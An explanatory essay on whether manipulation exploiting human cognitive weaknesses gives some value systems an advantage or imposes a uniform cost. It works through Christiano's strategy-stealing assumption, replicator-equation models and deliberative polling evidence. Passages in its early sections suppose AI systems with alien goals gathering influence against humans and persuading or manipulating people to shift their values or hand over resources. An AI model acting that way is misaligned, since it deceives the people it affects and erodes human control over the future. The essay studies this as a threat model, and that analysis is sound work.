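# Do exploitable human weaknesses favour particular values, or do they cost everyone alike?

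## The question and where it comes from

Manipulation influences people through weaknesses in their thinking rather than through reasons they could assess. Most philosophical writing on manipulation is about what it is and when it is wrong. A separate question is whether it helps some values spread at the expense of others, or leaves everyone worse off, when people with rival values can all use it.

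Suppose that two movements want opposite things from the state, one putting public order above almost everything else and the other personal liberty. Each spends a million on television advertisements designed to frighten viewers. The order movement shows burglars at the window, and the liberty movement shows police at the door. Real campaigns also use fear, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, gives as the most famous example the "mushroom cloud" advertisement that Lyndon Johnson ran against Barry Goldwater in 1964.

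The two campaigns may cancel out, with each winning as many people through fear as it loses to the other. The only results would then be two million spent and a public that overestimates the danger from both burglars and police. Or fear may favour one of the causes. If frightened people want protection, whatever frightened them, then even the liberty movement's own films may send some viewers to the party of order, and the movement could not fix this by writing better scripts.

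A value system's share of influence is the fraction of all people, resources or power that serves it. Campaigns that cancel out impose a uniform cost, which is a loss that leaves every share unchanged. A lasting gain for the order movement would be a directional effect, which raises some shares and lowers others.

### What counts as manipulation, and what it changes

An exploitable weakness is a regular feature of human thinking that lets someone change a person's beliefs, values or choices in a way the person would not endorse if they understood it. A well-known example is susceptibility to framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures are equivalent (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A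 surgeon can predict this effect, and few patients would be content to learn that the wording had decided their choice.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most of their answers under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Taken strictly, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits little besides subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum loosen it to hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But this leaves out open pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would include dressing up for a job interview.

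On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention to something of little relevance. Iago's manipulation of Othello is a common example. Fear-based advertising also fits this view when the danger is smaller than the advert makes it feel. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit it badly, so some philosophers explain these as forms of pressure, placing manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. For example, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is still unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise.

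Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both sorts of case, since it includes manipulation by deception and manipulation by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with influence being more manipulative the less it engages people's ability to reflect and deliberate. The definition at the start of this section is close to both. It leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, since a manipulator with a good cause still moves people towards that cause.

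The line between manipulation and honest argument is blurry. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna offers true premises and good reasoning for a conclusion she sincerely holds, but she withholds certain facts about fetal development because she expects Bob to draw the wrong lesson from them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Bob does assess reasons, but Anna has selected them. The weakness here is his trust in her as an honest broker, which is part of why her case persuades him. Breakey treats openly partisan politicians and salespeople differently because their audiences expect to hear one side.

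A value system is a set of ultimate aims and moral commitments. It is distinct from people's factual beliefs, votes and purchases, and much manipulation aims only at those. Someone who voted for Johnson after seeing the mushroom cloud need not have changed any value. They wanted to avoid dying in a nuclear war both before and after seeing the film. The film made such a war feel more likely under Goldwater. A credit card company that advertises a low "teaser" rate, another of Sunstein's cases, is trying to win customers, not change their values. So evidence that a technique moves votes or sales is only weak evidence that it moves values.

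Beliefs and purchases still matter to the question, because a value system's share of influence includes money and power as well as adherents. A swindler who persuades environmentalists to fund a worthless project doesn't change their values, but leaves them with less money to act on those values.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The question took its present form in writing on advanced AI, as a problem for an optimistic argument. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether the humans can expect to keep 99% of the future. He takes from Jessica Taylor an argument that they can. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI systems combined, and every group pursues influence as effectively as the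 AI systems do, then all hundred contestants are in the same position and each can expect a hundredth of the total.

Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* contains the proof behind this. Each of *n* players picks an action, and the players then receive non-negative shares that add up to 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they swap shares. Suppose one coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and a single rival coalition has the rest. The large coalition forms *k* − 1 blocks of the rival's size, and any players left over act as they like. Each block chooses its actions by the same rule as the rival, with any randomness in the rule drawn independently. By symmetry, the rival and each block have the same expected share, *s*. These *k* shares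 add up to at most 1, so *s* is at most 1/*k*, and the large coalition's expected share is at least (*k* − 1)/*k* whatever the unknown fact is. Setting *k* at 100 gives the example with 99 groups.

This modest guarantee secures a majority a share in proportion to its size but doesn't protect a minority. Taylor also proves that in some symmetric games a majority can take nearly everything. The guarantee also requires the majority to know the rival's strategy and be able to use it. Taylor points out that this can be difficult, because the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances, and it is not obvious how to adapt one agent's method to another's situation.

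Christiano made the ability to copy an explicit premise, called the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumed that whatever an AI with alien goals might do to shape the distant future, a human group of similar size can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which its holders can decide later how to use. Humans need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI built to fill the universe with paperclips has its goal from the start. Money is the plainest example, since the humans' AI can follow the same business plan and pay the profits into a different account. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and does not imply spying, since it is enough to find the strategy that the opponent could have used.

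Stated without reference to AI, the strategy-stealing assumption is that equally powerful people with different values can use any given way of gaining influence about equally well. Christiano thinks this is not strictly true, but close enough to serve as a working default while looking for exceptions. Some exceptions don't involve AI. People who prefer to collaborate with those who share their values are using a strategy that others can copy only if their own values are as common. A parliament with obscure rules may also allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no counterpart for another.

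In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this kind from contests that leave every participant worse off, and says people too often conflate the two. The distinction matters to him because it affects who has an interest in an agreement. Both sides in an arms race would rather have smaller arsenals, so both have an interest in agreeing to limits, however hard that is to do. A party whose values benefit from the contest may have no such interest. The same applies to the two movements with their frightening films. Both should welcome a truce if the films cancel each other out, but the order movement has much less reason to sign one if fear favours order.

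### Fragility and asymmetric persuasion

Two of the eleven failures on Christiano's list concern persuasion. Under the heading "persuasion as fragility" he imagines an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants". An opponent could change what Paul wants instead of killing him. If humans are easy to manipulate but insist on talking to one another, their openness becomes a liability. A simple defence would be to talk only under tightly controlled conditions, but they may not accept this, since people will shut themselves away from a physical danger more readily than they will give up contact with other people.

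"Asymmetric persuasion" is Christiano's term for the case in which people are more easily persuaded of some values than of others. A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win converts more readily than a subtler and more complicated set of values. Its holders can then gain influence through persuasion. Holders of the subtler values can buy the same airtime and hire the same writers, but they cannot switch to a more persuasive message without spreading somebody else's values. This breaks the symmetry in Taylor's game, because two players who take the same action now receive different shares depending on what each is promoting.

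Christiano judged asymmetric persuasion the more important of the two because it matters even before powerful AI systems exist, and he credited Wei Dai, a prominent critic in the discussion under the essay, with emphasising it. He had mixed feelings about it, since values have always drifted between generations, partly through argument, and he endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation. But he would not be reassured if someone used a brute-force search to find an argument that converted people to maximising complexity.

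A value may win converts easily because the reasons for it are good, rather than because of any weakness in the people it persuades. The question about exploitable weaknesses is therefore narrower than the question of asymmetric persuasion in general, since it concerns only the ease that comes from manipulating people.

A majority that can't copy a minority's strategy doesn't necessarily lose. Christiano notes in closing that a majority can often just stop a minority from doing something harmful. If the minority's strategy is persuasion, the majority can only do this for a limited time, because a minority that persuades enough people becomes the majority.

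In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden regrouped the failures under three causes. The first is that some goals make influence intrinsically easier to gather. The second is that real contests are not zero-sum, so threats to destroy value can be advantageous. The third is that humans care about things other than long-term influence. Both persuasion failures fit under the third cause, because people want to stay in touch with the rest of the world "without going insane". But Finnveden also places both under the first. Where humans are an important part of the strategic environment, it helps to have values that are easy to argue for. Some values also depend on living humans to work out what the resources should eventually go to, so an attack on people's judgement damages those values more than others.

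Fragility, like asymmetric persuasion, can favour particular values. If manipulation wins converts for one value more easily than for its rivals, and nothing offsets this, that value's share rises. Fragility harms everyone alike only if everyone is equally fragile. In Christiano's example, an opponent can change what Paul wants while a paperclip-making AI keeps its goal, so the humans' share shrinks. Among humans alone, the losses might balance if every movement lost members and money to manipulation at the same rate, but they might also fall harder on some people than on others. Someone with a fixed creed can stop listening to strangers without much harm to the creed, while someone who still hopes to learn what is worth wanting has to keep listening. Wei Dai develops this difference in his argument about simple and uncertain values.

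Some values can lose more than others even if nobody's values change. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano says he is particularly worried about people giving their resources to some AI with different goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Those people would lose the power to act on their values while still holding them.

An advantage can thus lie in the position (the value someone promotes), the target (the person under influence) or the persuader. As an example of the last, Carlsmith lists, in addition to "persuasion asymmetries", the advantage that agents willing to lie and cheat have over agents who are not. The order movement might gain from its films because fear suits its message, because the supporters of liberty frighten more easily, or because the liberty movement has scruples about frightening people and does not show its own film.

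## What a uniform cost is and how it differs from an advantage

Whether manipulation imposes a uniform cost depends on how its losses are spread across value systems. The replicator equation, which biologists use to study competition between types of animal, gives the exact condition.

### Growth rates and shares

The equation describes how the mix of types in a population changes when some grow faster than others. Taylor and Jonker offered it in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). The evolution can also be cultural, meaning change in beliefs and norms over time. Here the types are value systems, and each type's size is the amount of influence that serves it.

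Argasinski and Broom (2012), in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, start from amounts and work towards shares. Say that value system *i* has an amount of influence *nᵢ* that grows at the rate *rᵢ*, so that d*nᵢ*/d*t* = *rᵢnᵢ*. A rate of 0.03 means growth of about 3% per period, and a shrinking movement has a negative rate. The share of value system *i* is *xᵢ* = *nᵢ*/*N*, where *N* is everyone's influence added together. Differentiating this gives the replicator equation:

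d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *R*)

*R* is the average growth rate, with each value system weighted by its share. A value system's share rises when its growth rate is above *R* and falls when it is below. So a movement can gain members every year and still lose share if its rivals grow faster.

Suppose that manipulation drains influence from every value system at the same rate, *c*. Each growth rate falls to *rᵢ* − *c*, and the average, *R*, also falls by *c* because the shares add up to 1. The difference *rᵢ* − *R* doesn't change, so every share moves as it did before. A uniform cost is therefore a loss that lowers all growth rates by the same amount by taking the same percentage of each value system's influence.

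If the losses differ, so that value system *i* loses at rate *cᵢ* and the average loss rate is *C*, manipulation changes the growth of its share, *xᵢ*, by −*xᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *C*). A value system that loses less than the average therefore gains share. Any set of losses can be split into the average, which makes everyone poorer, and the departures from it, which change the shares. Real cases probably have some of each.

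The movements' shares can still change under a uniform cost, because the definition compares what happens with the manipulation to what would have happened without it. If the liberty movement was already gaining on the order movement because liberty supporters had more children, it keeps gaining at the same pace.

The definition also has to account for where the manipulator's gains go. Suppose value system A has 90 units of influence and B has 10, and a swindler takes 10% from each and spends it on a third cause, C. A now has 81 units, B has 9 and C has 10. A still has nine times as much influence as B, but A's share of the total has fallen from 90% to 81% and B's from 10% to 9%. The loss is uniform only if what was taken is wasted or goes back to the value systems in proportion to their size.

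### Equal treatment and unequal results

People often assume that a weakness is neutral if everyone has it to the same degree. The table shows four ways of treating A and B equally, each starting from 90 and 10.

| What happens | A afterwards | B afterwards | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side loses 10% of its influence | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Each side loses 5 units | 85 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 5% of each side converts to the other | 86 | 14 | 14% |
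| Conversions depend on contact and are equally likely in both directions | 90 | 10 | 10% |

An equal loss in units hurts the smaller side more. If A has 90 units and B has 10, losing five takes half of B's units but only about a twentieth of A's. A second loss of five would leave A with 80 and B with nothing. Losses are equal in units when the amount doesn't depend on the victim's size, as when two churches each pay a lawyer to answer the same malicious rumour. The two movements that each spent a million on frightening films bore a uniform cost only if they started out equally rich.

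Equal rates of conversion help the smaller side. If A has 90% of the population, B has 10%, and 5% of each side switches in every period, A loses 4.5 percentage points and gains 0.5 in the first period, which leaves it with 86%. *Model 2*, a page of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural change, covers this case as unbiased mutation. If *p* is A's share and a fraction *μ* of each side switches in every period, A's next share is *p*(1 − *μ*) + (1 − *p*)*μ*. The two shares approach 50% from any starting point. With *μ* at 5%, the gap between A's share and 50% shrinks by a tenth each period, so A falls from 90% to about 64% after ten periods. With more than two value systems, all drift towards equal shares.

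Manipulation that scrambled people's values at random would still have a directional effect, because it would erode whatever most people believed.

The result changes when conversions depend on contact between the sides. Suppose there are 90 supporters of A and 10 of B, and each listens to one person chosen at random. About nine of A's supporters will hear a supporter of B, and about nine of B's will hear a supporter of A. If a third of those who hear the other side switch, three people cross in each direction and the shares don't change, because A has nine times as many speakers but only a ninth as many people to convert.

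Advertising could follow either pattern. If both sides buy the same amount of airtime although one is larger, each may reach everyone on the other side, and the minority gains. If each side buys airtime in proportion to its resources, the conversions balance as they do in conversation. The second case is closer to the strategy-stealing assumption, since equal resources produce equal results.

In *Model 6*, from the same tutorial, unbiased copying leaves the shares unchanged on average, but chance can change them substantially in a small group. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, illustrates this with five imaginary restaurants. Diners arrive one at a time and choose a restaurant with a probability that rises in proportion to its number of guests, while each guest has a 2% chance of leaving at every step. The restaurants are identical, yet some fill up more than others, and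 the most popular one changes during the evening. Jansson suggests random copying as a null hypothesis for markets in which people can see what others choose. It can also serve as a null hypothesis for values. A value's rise in one country over one generation could be luck, so it is weak evidence that anything favours that value.

Jansson then adds conformity, meaning that people copy common choices disproportionately often. The simulation does this by raising each restaurant's number of guests to a power greater than 1, and one restaurant comes to dominate. If the power is 2 and the sides stand at 90 and 10, about 99% of newcomers choose the larger side. A persuader who exploits conformity by telling people what most others think would therefore help the majority at the minority's expense, even if everyone were equally prone to conform.

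### Losses that are uniform only at first sight

A loss that is equal by one measure can also affect competitors unequally. Argasinski and Broom replace the single growth rate with separate figures for births and deaths, and find that some factors that look neutral in the standard theory then affect the outcome. One of their models covers animals that may die before they breed, much as members of a movement may leave before they recruit anyone.

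Suppose two movements each have 100 people and grow by 20% a year. The first keeps 80 of its members, and each of these recruits half a person on average, which makes 120. The second keeps only 60, but each recruits one person on average, which also makes 120. Then a series of scams makes the public wary of strangers, and every recruiter brings in a quarter of a person less per year on average. The loyal movement ends the year with 80 members and 20 recruits, so it has stopped growing. The high-turnover movement has 60 members and 45 recruits, so it still grows by 5%. The drop was the same for each recruiter, but the loyal movement lost more recruits in total because it had more recruiters.

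Crowding raises a different difficulty. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, show that the replicator equation may fail when types differ in how fast they grow on their own as well as in how they fare against each other. For two types their equation becomes

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁*x*₂[(*r*₁ − *r*₂) + *N*(*f*₁ − *f*₂)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which the two types would grow without any encounters, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ measure how well each type does from encounters. The equation still includes the total, *N*, so something that reduces both types equally can change what happens next.

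A uniform cost can later give one side an advantage. Suppose the order movement gains two percentage points a year on the liberty movement through upbringing, while liberty gains one point a year on order through public debate for every thousand politically active people. With three thousand active people, liberty gains a net one point a year. If disgust at the manipulation on both sides then drives two thirds of each movement out of politics, their shares stay the same at first. But with only a thousand active people left, there is less debate, and order gains a net one point a year.

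The definition is still useful despite these complications. If we know that everyone lost 10%, we know what has happened to the shares so far, but we may not know how they will change later.

### How a small advantage grows

When only two value systems compete and manipulation gives one of them a constant edge, the replicator equation simplifies to

d*x*/d*t* = *s*·*x*(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the share of the favoured value and *s* is the difference in growth rates. *Model 3*, again from Mesoudi's tutorial, reaches the equivalent rule for separate time steps by way of individual encounters. Each person without the favoured value meets someone at random and, if that person has it, adopts it with probability *s*. The product *x*(1 − *x*) appears because a conversion needs one person from each side.

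The solution is easiest to read in odds, which are the favoured share divided by the other share. The odds multiply by e^(*st*) over *t* periods. With *s* at 0.02, they multiply by about 7.4 over 100 periods, so a value that starts at 50% ends at about 88%, and one that starts at 10% ends at about 45%. But the value that starts at 10% gains less than a fifth of a percentage point in the first period, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

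The change in *s* depends on the difference between the two conversion rates. If 30% of encounters with A's supporters convert the listener and 28% of encounters with B's do, the shares move just as they would if the figures were 2% and zero. The first society has far more manipulation, and its people change sides far more often. We therefore can't tell from the amount of manipulation in a society whether it favours anyone.

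The favoured value spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly while it has few supporters, fast in the middle, and slowly again when few people are left to convert. In one of the tutorial's simulations, with 10,000 people and *s* at 0.1, a value held by 1% completely replaces its rival within 150 generations. The curve looks different if people can convert without meeting a supporter, for instance because only one side has a television station. If 5% of the remaining people convert in each period, the favoured side grows from nothing to half the population in about 14 periods. If conversion requires contact, a side that starts at 1% needs more than 90 periods to reach half at the same 5% rate. Hybrid seed corn and postage stamps both spread along S-shaped curves, but according to *Model 3*, many processes besides biased copying can produce one.

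This assumes that the edge lasts. Viewers may get used to frightening films, or the other side may learn to counter them. If an edge of 0.02 disappears after ten periods, a value that began at 50% has reached only 55%, and one that began at 10% has reached about 12%. Jansson notes that some cultural trends rise and then decline. A few years of a favourable trend don't justify projecting it over a century unless there is some reason to think its cause will persist.

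Undirected conversion also limits an advantage. Suppose A has an edge of 0.02, and 5% of each side also switches every period for no particular reason. Under the two equations combined, A settles at about 55%. If only 0.1% switch, A settles at about 95%. So a society whose people change their values easily may be less exposed to a slow takeover than one whose people rarely do, provided that most of the changes have no direction.

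### Where an advantage can enter

An advantage can come from the position someone promotes, from the persuader or from the person they are trying to influence. *Context congruence*, a study of how people learn cultural habits, describes a related set of three biases that Boyd and Richerson distinguished. People may prefer to copy an idea because of its content, because of who shows it to them, or because it is common or rare.

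The content of an idea corresponds to the position, and the person who shows it corresponds to the persuader. *Model 4* illustrates bias based on the person with learners who copy the successful or the old. If the old mostly hold one set of values, copying them spreads those values whatever their content. Copying common or rare ideas helps a value system according to how many people hold it, as conformity does, so no value is sure to keep the benefit. The scheme describes how learners choose between ideas and has no separate category for the target, which matters here because the holders of one value may be easier to persuade than the holders of another.

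The two film campaigns show how the three combine. Suppose each movement shows its film in proportion to its size, so that equally persuasive films would leave each movement's share of supporters unchanged. Suppose also that fear suits the message of order, and the order film converts 6% of the liberty supporters who see it, while the liberty film converts 4% of the order supporters who see it. The order movement's edge, *s*, is then 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and it comes from the position itself.

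The targets may also differ in how easily they frighten. If supporters of order frighten more easily, so that any film is one and a half times as effective on them, the liberty film converts 6% of them, the same rate as the order film, and the edge is zero. If supporters of liberty frighten more easily instead, the order film converts 9% of them and the edge rises to 0.05.

Differences between persuaders are counted in the same way. If the targets are equally nervous but scruples lead the liberty movement to show its film half as often, its 4% effectively falls to 2%, and the order movement's edge is 0.04. If liberty supporters are also more nervous, the edge is 0.07.

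For this reason, evidence about one entry point can't settle who gains overall. An experiment might show that frightened people are more receptive to calls for order, yet the movement calling for order might gain nothing because its own supporters are just as easy to frighten away. Unchanged shares also don't prove that none of these asymmetries exists, since two large ones could cancel out, though an exact balance would be a coincidence and might not last if technology or the law changed.

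### Who has reason to agree to a remedy

Christiano says that, roughly, the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are possible. He thinks present decisions affect the distant future mostly by changing the relative influence of those preferences or by causing extinction. If he is right, a uniform cost from manipulation matters little in the very long run unless it makes a catastrophe more likely, whereas even a small effect that favours some values over others could matter a great deal. Either kind of effect is still bad for the people who are cheated and frightened.

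Carlsmith distinguishes contests that harm everyone from contests that favour some values, and illustrates the limits of agreement with a race to settle the universe in which competitors burn resources to go faster. Even a competitor that wants those resources only to make paperclips would rather waste less of them, so it has reason to agree to a slower race. But a competitor that likes burning resources, and gets ahead by doing so, has no reason to agree.

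In that situation the others have to prevent or restrain the competition. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because a power strong enough to do it could bring tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such restraint.

Manipulation often harms both sides while giving one an advantage over the other. Suppose that a war of frightening films reduces A's influence by 10%, from 90 to 81, and B's by 20%, from 10 to 8. Both have lost influence, but A's share of their combined influence has risen from 90% to 91%. A's leaders should welcome a truce if they want to get as much done as possible, but refuse one if they care about their position relative to B. Leaders who care only about their share would have no reason to end even a uniform cost, because ending it would leave their share unchanged.

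Some groups may want their rivals to have less. Lukas Finnveden includes this among the failures of strategy-stealing in *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, and notes that such groups may try to reduce the total. He also observes that small groups have less incentive to contribute to public goods, although they benefit from them equally. Protecting the public from manipulation is arguably a public good. If A spends 9 of its 90 units on teaching everyone to recognise deceptive advertising and B spends none of its 10, A is left with 81 and B's share rises from 10% to about 11%, even before the teaching has any effect. All sides have a reason to want a uniform cost removed, but they can still disagree about who should pay for removing it.

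When manipulation favours one side, that side has a reason to resist limits on it. Christiano has written elsewhere about separating deliberation from competition, so that what people come to value doesn't depend on who is winning. He warns that many ways of doing this would limit persuasion by buying advertisements or shouting at people, which would disadvantage some people, such as those with a lot of money to spend and those whose positions sound best in shouting matches. He expects that people with these advantages may use them, while they still can, to block the limits.

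A movement can oppose a limit on manipulation without gaining from the manipulation. The liberty movement might oppose a ban on frightening films because it opposes censorship, even if it loses supporters every year because of the films. A movement may also misjudge its own interests, especially when the yearly effect is a fraction of a percentage point.

Agreement may be easier before anyone knows which side an advantage will favour. Christiano argues that two people who don't yet know which of them will end up with more power would both like to promise each other decent treatment, but that the chance is gone once the result is clear. The same could apply to a new persuasion technique. As long as each movement thinks the technique is as likely to hurt it as to help it, its leaders have much the same reason to restrict the technique as they would if the cost were uniform.

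Making only some people harder to manipulate can give one value an advantage where there was none. In the case where the two films balanced, fear suited the message of order, but order's supporters were more nervous, which made them easier targets for the liberty film. A school programme that calmed only those supporters would cut the liberty film's success from 6% to 4% and leave the order film at 6%. Order would then have an edge of 0.02, enough to grow from half the population to 88% in a hundred periods.

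## Favoured compared with what

The claim that fear favours the order movement is incomplete without a baseline to compare the movement's support with. The baseline could be current opinion, opinion after a balanced discussion, what people would endorse after ideal reflection, or the moral truth. Whether the same films favour the movement can depend on which baseline is used.

### Four baselines and one example

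Suppose the two movements each have the support of half the public when their films go out, and order has 54% afterwards. Order has gained four points on its earlier support, which is the easiest baseline to measure. But if order would have reached 55% without the films, they lowered its support by a point. The definition of a uniform cost therefore uses opinion as it would have been without the films.

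Existing opinion may also owe a lot to earlier manipulation or force. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Similarly, decades of frightening films might have raised support for order to 50%. Ending the films would then seem to favour liberty, although it would only stop order's existing advantage from growing.

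Now suppose that opinion would have stayed at 50% without the films, but that a balanced discussion would have raised support for order to 60%, by teaching people that burglary is more common than they thought and police abuse rarer. By this standard, support for order is six points short, even though the films raised it, as discussion would have, by a worse method.

Ideal reflection means thinking with full information, plenty of time and no mistakes in reasoning. Perhaps after years of it, some supporters of order would decide that their support came mostly from disliking their noisy neighbours, and support for order would settle at 45%. The actual figure of 54% would then be nine points too high, and a balanced discussion would have widened the gap.

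The last baseline is moral truth. If liberty matters more than order, everyone who favours order is mistaken, and the films added to their number. The balanced discussion would have added even more. If order matters more, the films did some good. No survey can settle which matters more.

Only the comparison with a world without the films measures their effect. The other three baselines are standards for judging where opinion ended up. A movement deciding whether to sign a truce needs to know only how the films changed its share, but a citizen worried that the films have led the public astray also needs one of the other standards.

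### Fair processes with unequal results

Balanced discussion is an attractive standard because it seems neutral, but political philosophers have long distinguished two kinds of neutrality. A policy has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it do not assume that one way of life is better than another, and neutrality of effect if it helps or hinders every way of life equally. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), explained neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally. Will Kymlicka replied in 1989 that liberals such as John Rawls need only neutral justification. Rawls held that any just constitution will affect which doctrines gain followers over time, and that trying to prevent this is futile.

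A process that leaves some values with fewer adherents isn't necessarily unfair to them. A state can defend religious freedom without any opinion on which faith is true, yet a church that kept its members by legal compulsion will shrink once they can leave. Similarly, if frightening films have been winning support for order, banning them will reduce that support, and leaders of the movement for order will call the ban biased. They will be right about the effect, but the ban may still have a justification that doesn't depend on the merits of order. A manipulative campaign, likewise, isn't made fair by leaving every movement's share of support unchanged.

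Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, tested whether balanced discussion consistently moves opinion in one direction. They used data from Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups and questions a panel of experts. The participants answer the same survey before and after. Critics on both sides had suspected such events of bias. Richard Posner saw the movement for deliberative democracy as "a power grab by the articulate class", while the economist Dean Baker said that a set of forums on the US budget with a prominent conservative funder was a propaganda exercise.

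Gastil and colleagues collected 65 survey statements on which participants had significantly changed their views, from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed five values. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the change in each statement's support, scoring a rise from 36% to 51% as +15.

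| Value expressed by the statement | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism, as opposed to conservatism | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism, as opposed to nationalism | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism, as opposed to hierarchy | 0.17 |
| Collectivism, as opposed to individualism | 0.11 |

On average, opinion moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan statements and perhaps towards egalitarian and collectivist ones, but neither left nor right. The evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation. Only the result for cosmopolitanism passed the usual 5% threshold, in a one-tailed test, and with five independent tests there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The reported p-value for collectivism, 0.09, looks like a mistake, because a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements should give about 0.19. The sample also left out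 every statement on which opinion hardly moved, and many statements came from the same event, so they were not really independent.

In an analysis added later, the researchers divided the statements into 25 claims about facts (such as that freer trade means more jobs), 19 personal opinions and 21 policy recommendations. Among the factual claims, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. So the clearest movement was in beliefs about the world, which people can change without changing any ultimate aim.

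The reason the beliefs moved is less clear. The participants may simply have learned things that happened to support a cosmopolitan outlook. But Gastil and colleagues also suggest that constant talk of the common good may prime people to think in collectivist terms, and that treating everyone in the room equally may prime them to favour equality elsewhere. They add that some conservative ideas, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortunes, are uncomfortable to voice in a diverse group. If priming and embarrassment produced the shift, the discussion worked partly through exploitable weaknesses, and its result is a poor standard for judging other kinds of influence.

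In *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest*, the British charity Involve reads the evidence more confidently, taking the 2010 study to suggest that deliberation promotes a set of values through its structure and principles. It also cites a British poll in which more people came to agree that voters should put the public interest before their own and their family's. That statement is much closer to a value than a claim about trade, but it is only one item, and an event that asks strangers to consider public policy together is likely to affect how they respond to it.

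A larger and better-controlled study supports the cosmopolitan half of the pattern and counts against the collectivist half. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Deliberative Poll that brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered much the same questions without taking part, and its views barely changed. Among participating Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62% among Republicans and from 66% to 88% among Democrats.

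Several collectivist proposals lost support at the same event. Among Democrats, support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and support for automatic enrolment in a more generous Medicare fell from 70% to 56%. Support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. But both parties also became more hostile to cutting corporation tax, so the participants did not simply turn against the left's economics. Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on regions with different conditions. Someone could accept these concerns about consequences while remaining just as committed to equality.

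It is less clear why views on immigration shifted. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances without legal status, and their perspectives formed part of the discussion. Each party's feelings towards the other also warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale. Hearing from people close to those affected may correct a false picture of immigrants, or it may sway listeners through sympathy for whoever happens to be represented. We can't tell from the study whether the shift would have been as large if the most prominent stories had come from workers who blamed immigrants for low wages.

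*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people voice in discussion strongly predicts how their group's opinion will move. The link is stronger when speakers justify their views well, but novel arguments do not strengthen it. We would expect this if people respond to good reasons, though they may also respond to the number of voices. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* randomly assigned people to groups discussing US fiscal policy, and measured movement on a general left–right scale separately from movement on the topic. It found persuasion of both kinds, and no sign of the usual small-group result in which people end up more extreme. Even a left–right scale is only an indirect measure of ultimate values, so deliberation studies still provide little evidence about whether fair discussion changes what people care about most.

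### Favouring truth and favouring values

A process can have a direction because it tends to spread true beliefs. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this idea in a 2017 essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. His follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019, audio version by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast), describes a symmetric weapon as one that works as well for bad people as for good ones. Violence and rhetoric are supposed to be symmetric, since either side can hire thugs or speechwriters. Logical debate is asymmetric because it is stronger in the hands of "the good guys" (passage in the wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons*). Alexander says this holds only when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and grants that these conditions may never occur.

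The argument assumes that the side with the facts also has good values. That may often be true, but a cruel policy can do exactly what its supporters say it will, and an accurate debate about its effects would not weaken their case. Debate directly favours true claims, and it favours a value only to the extent that the case for acting on that value depends on true claims.

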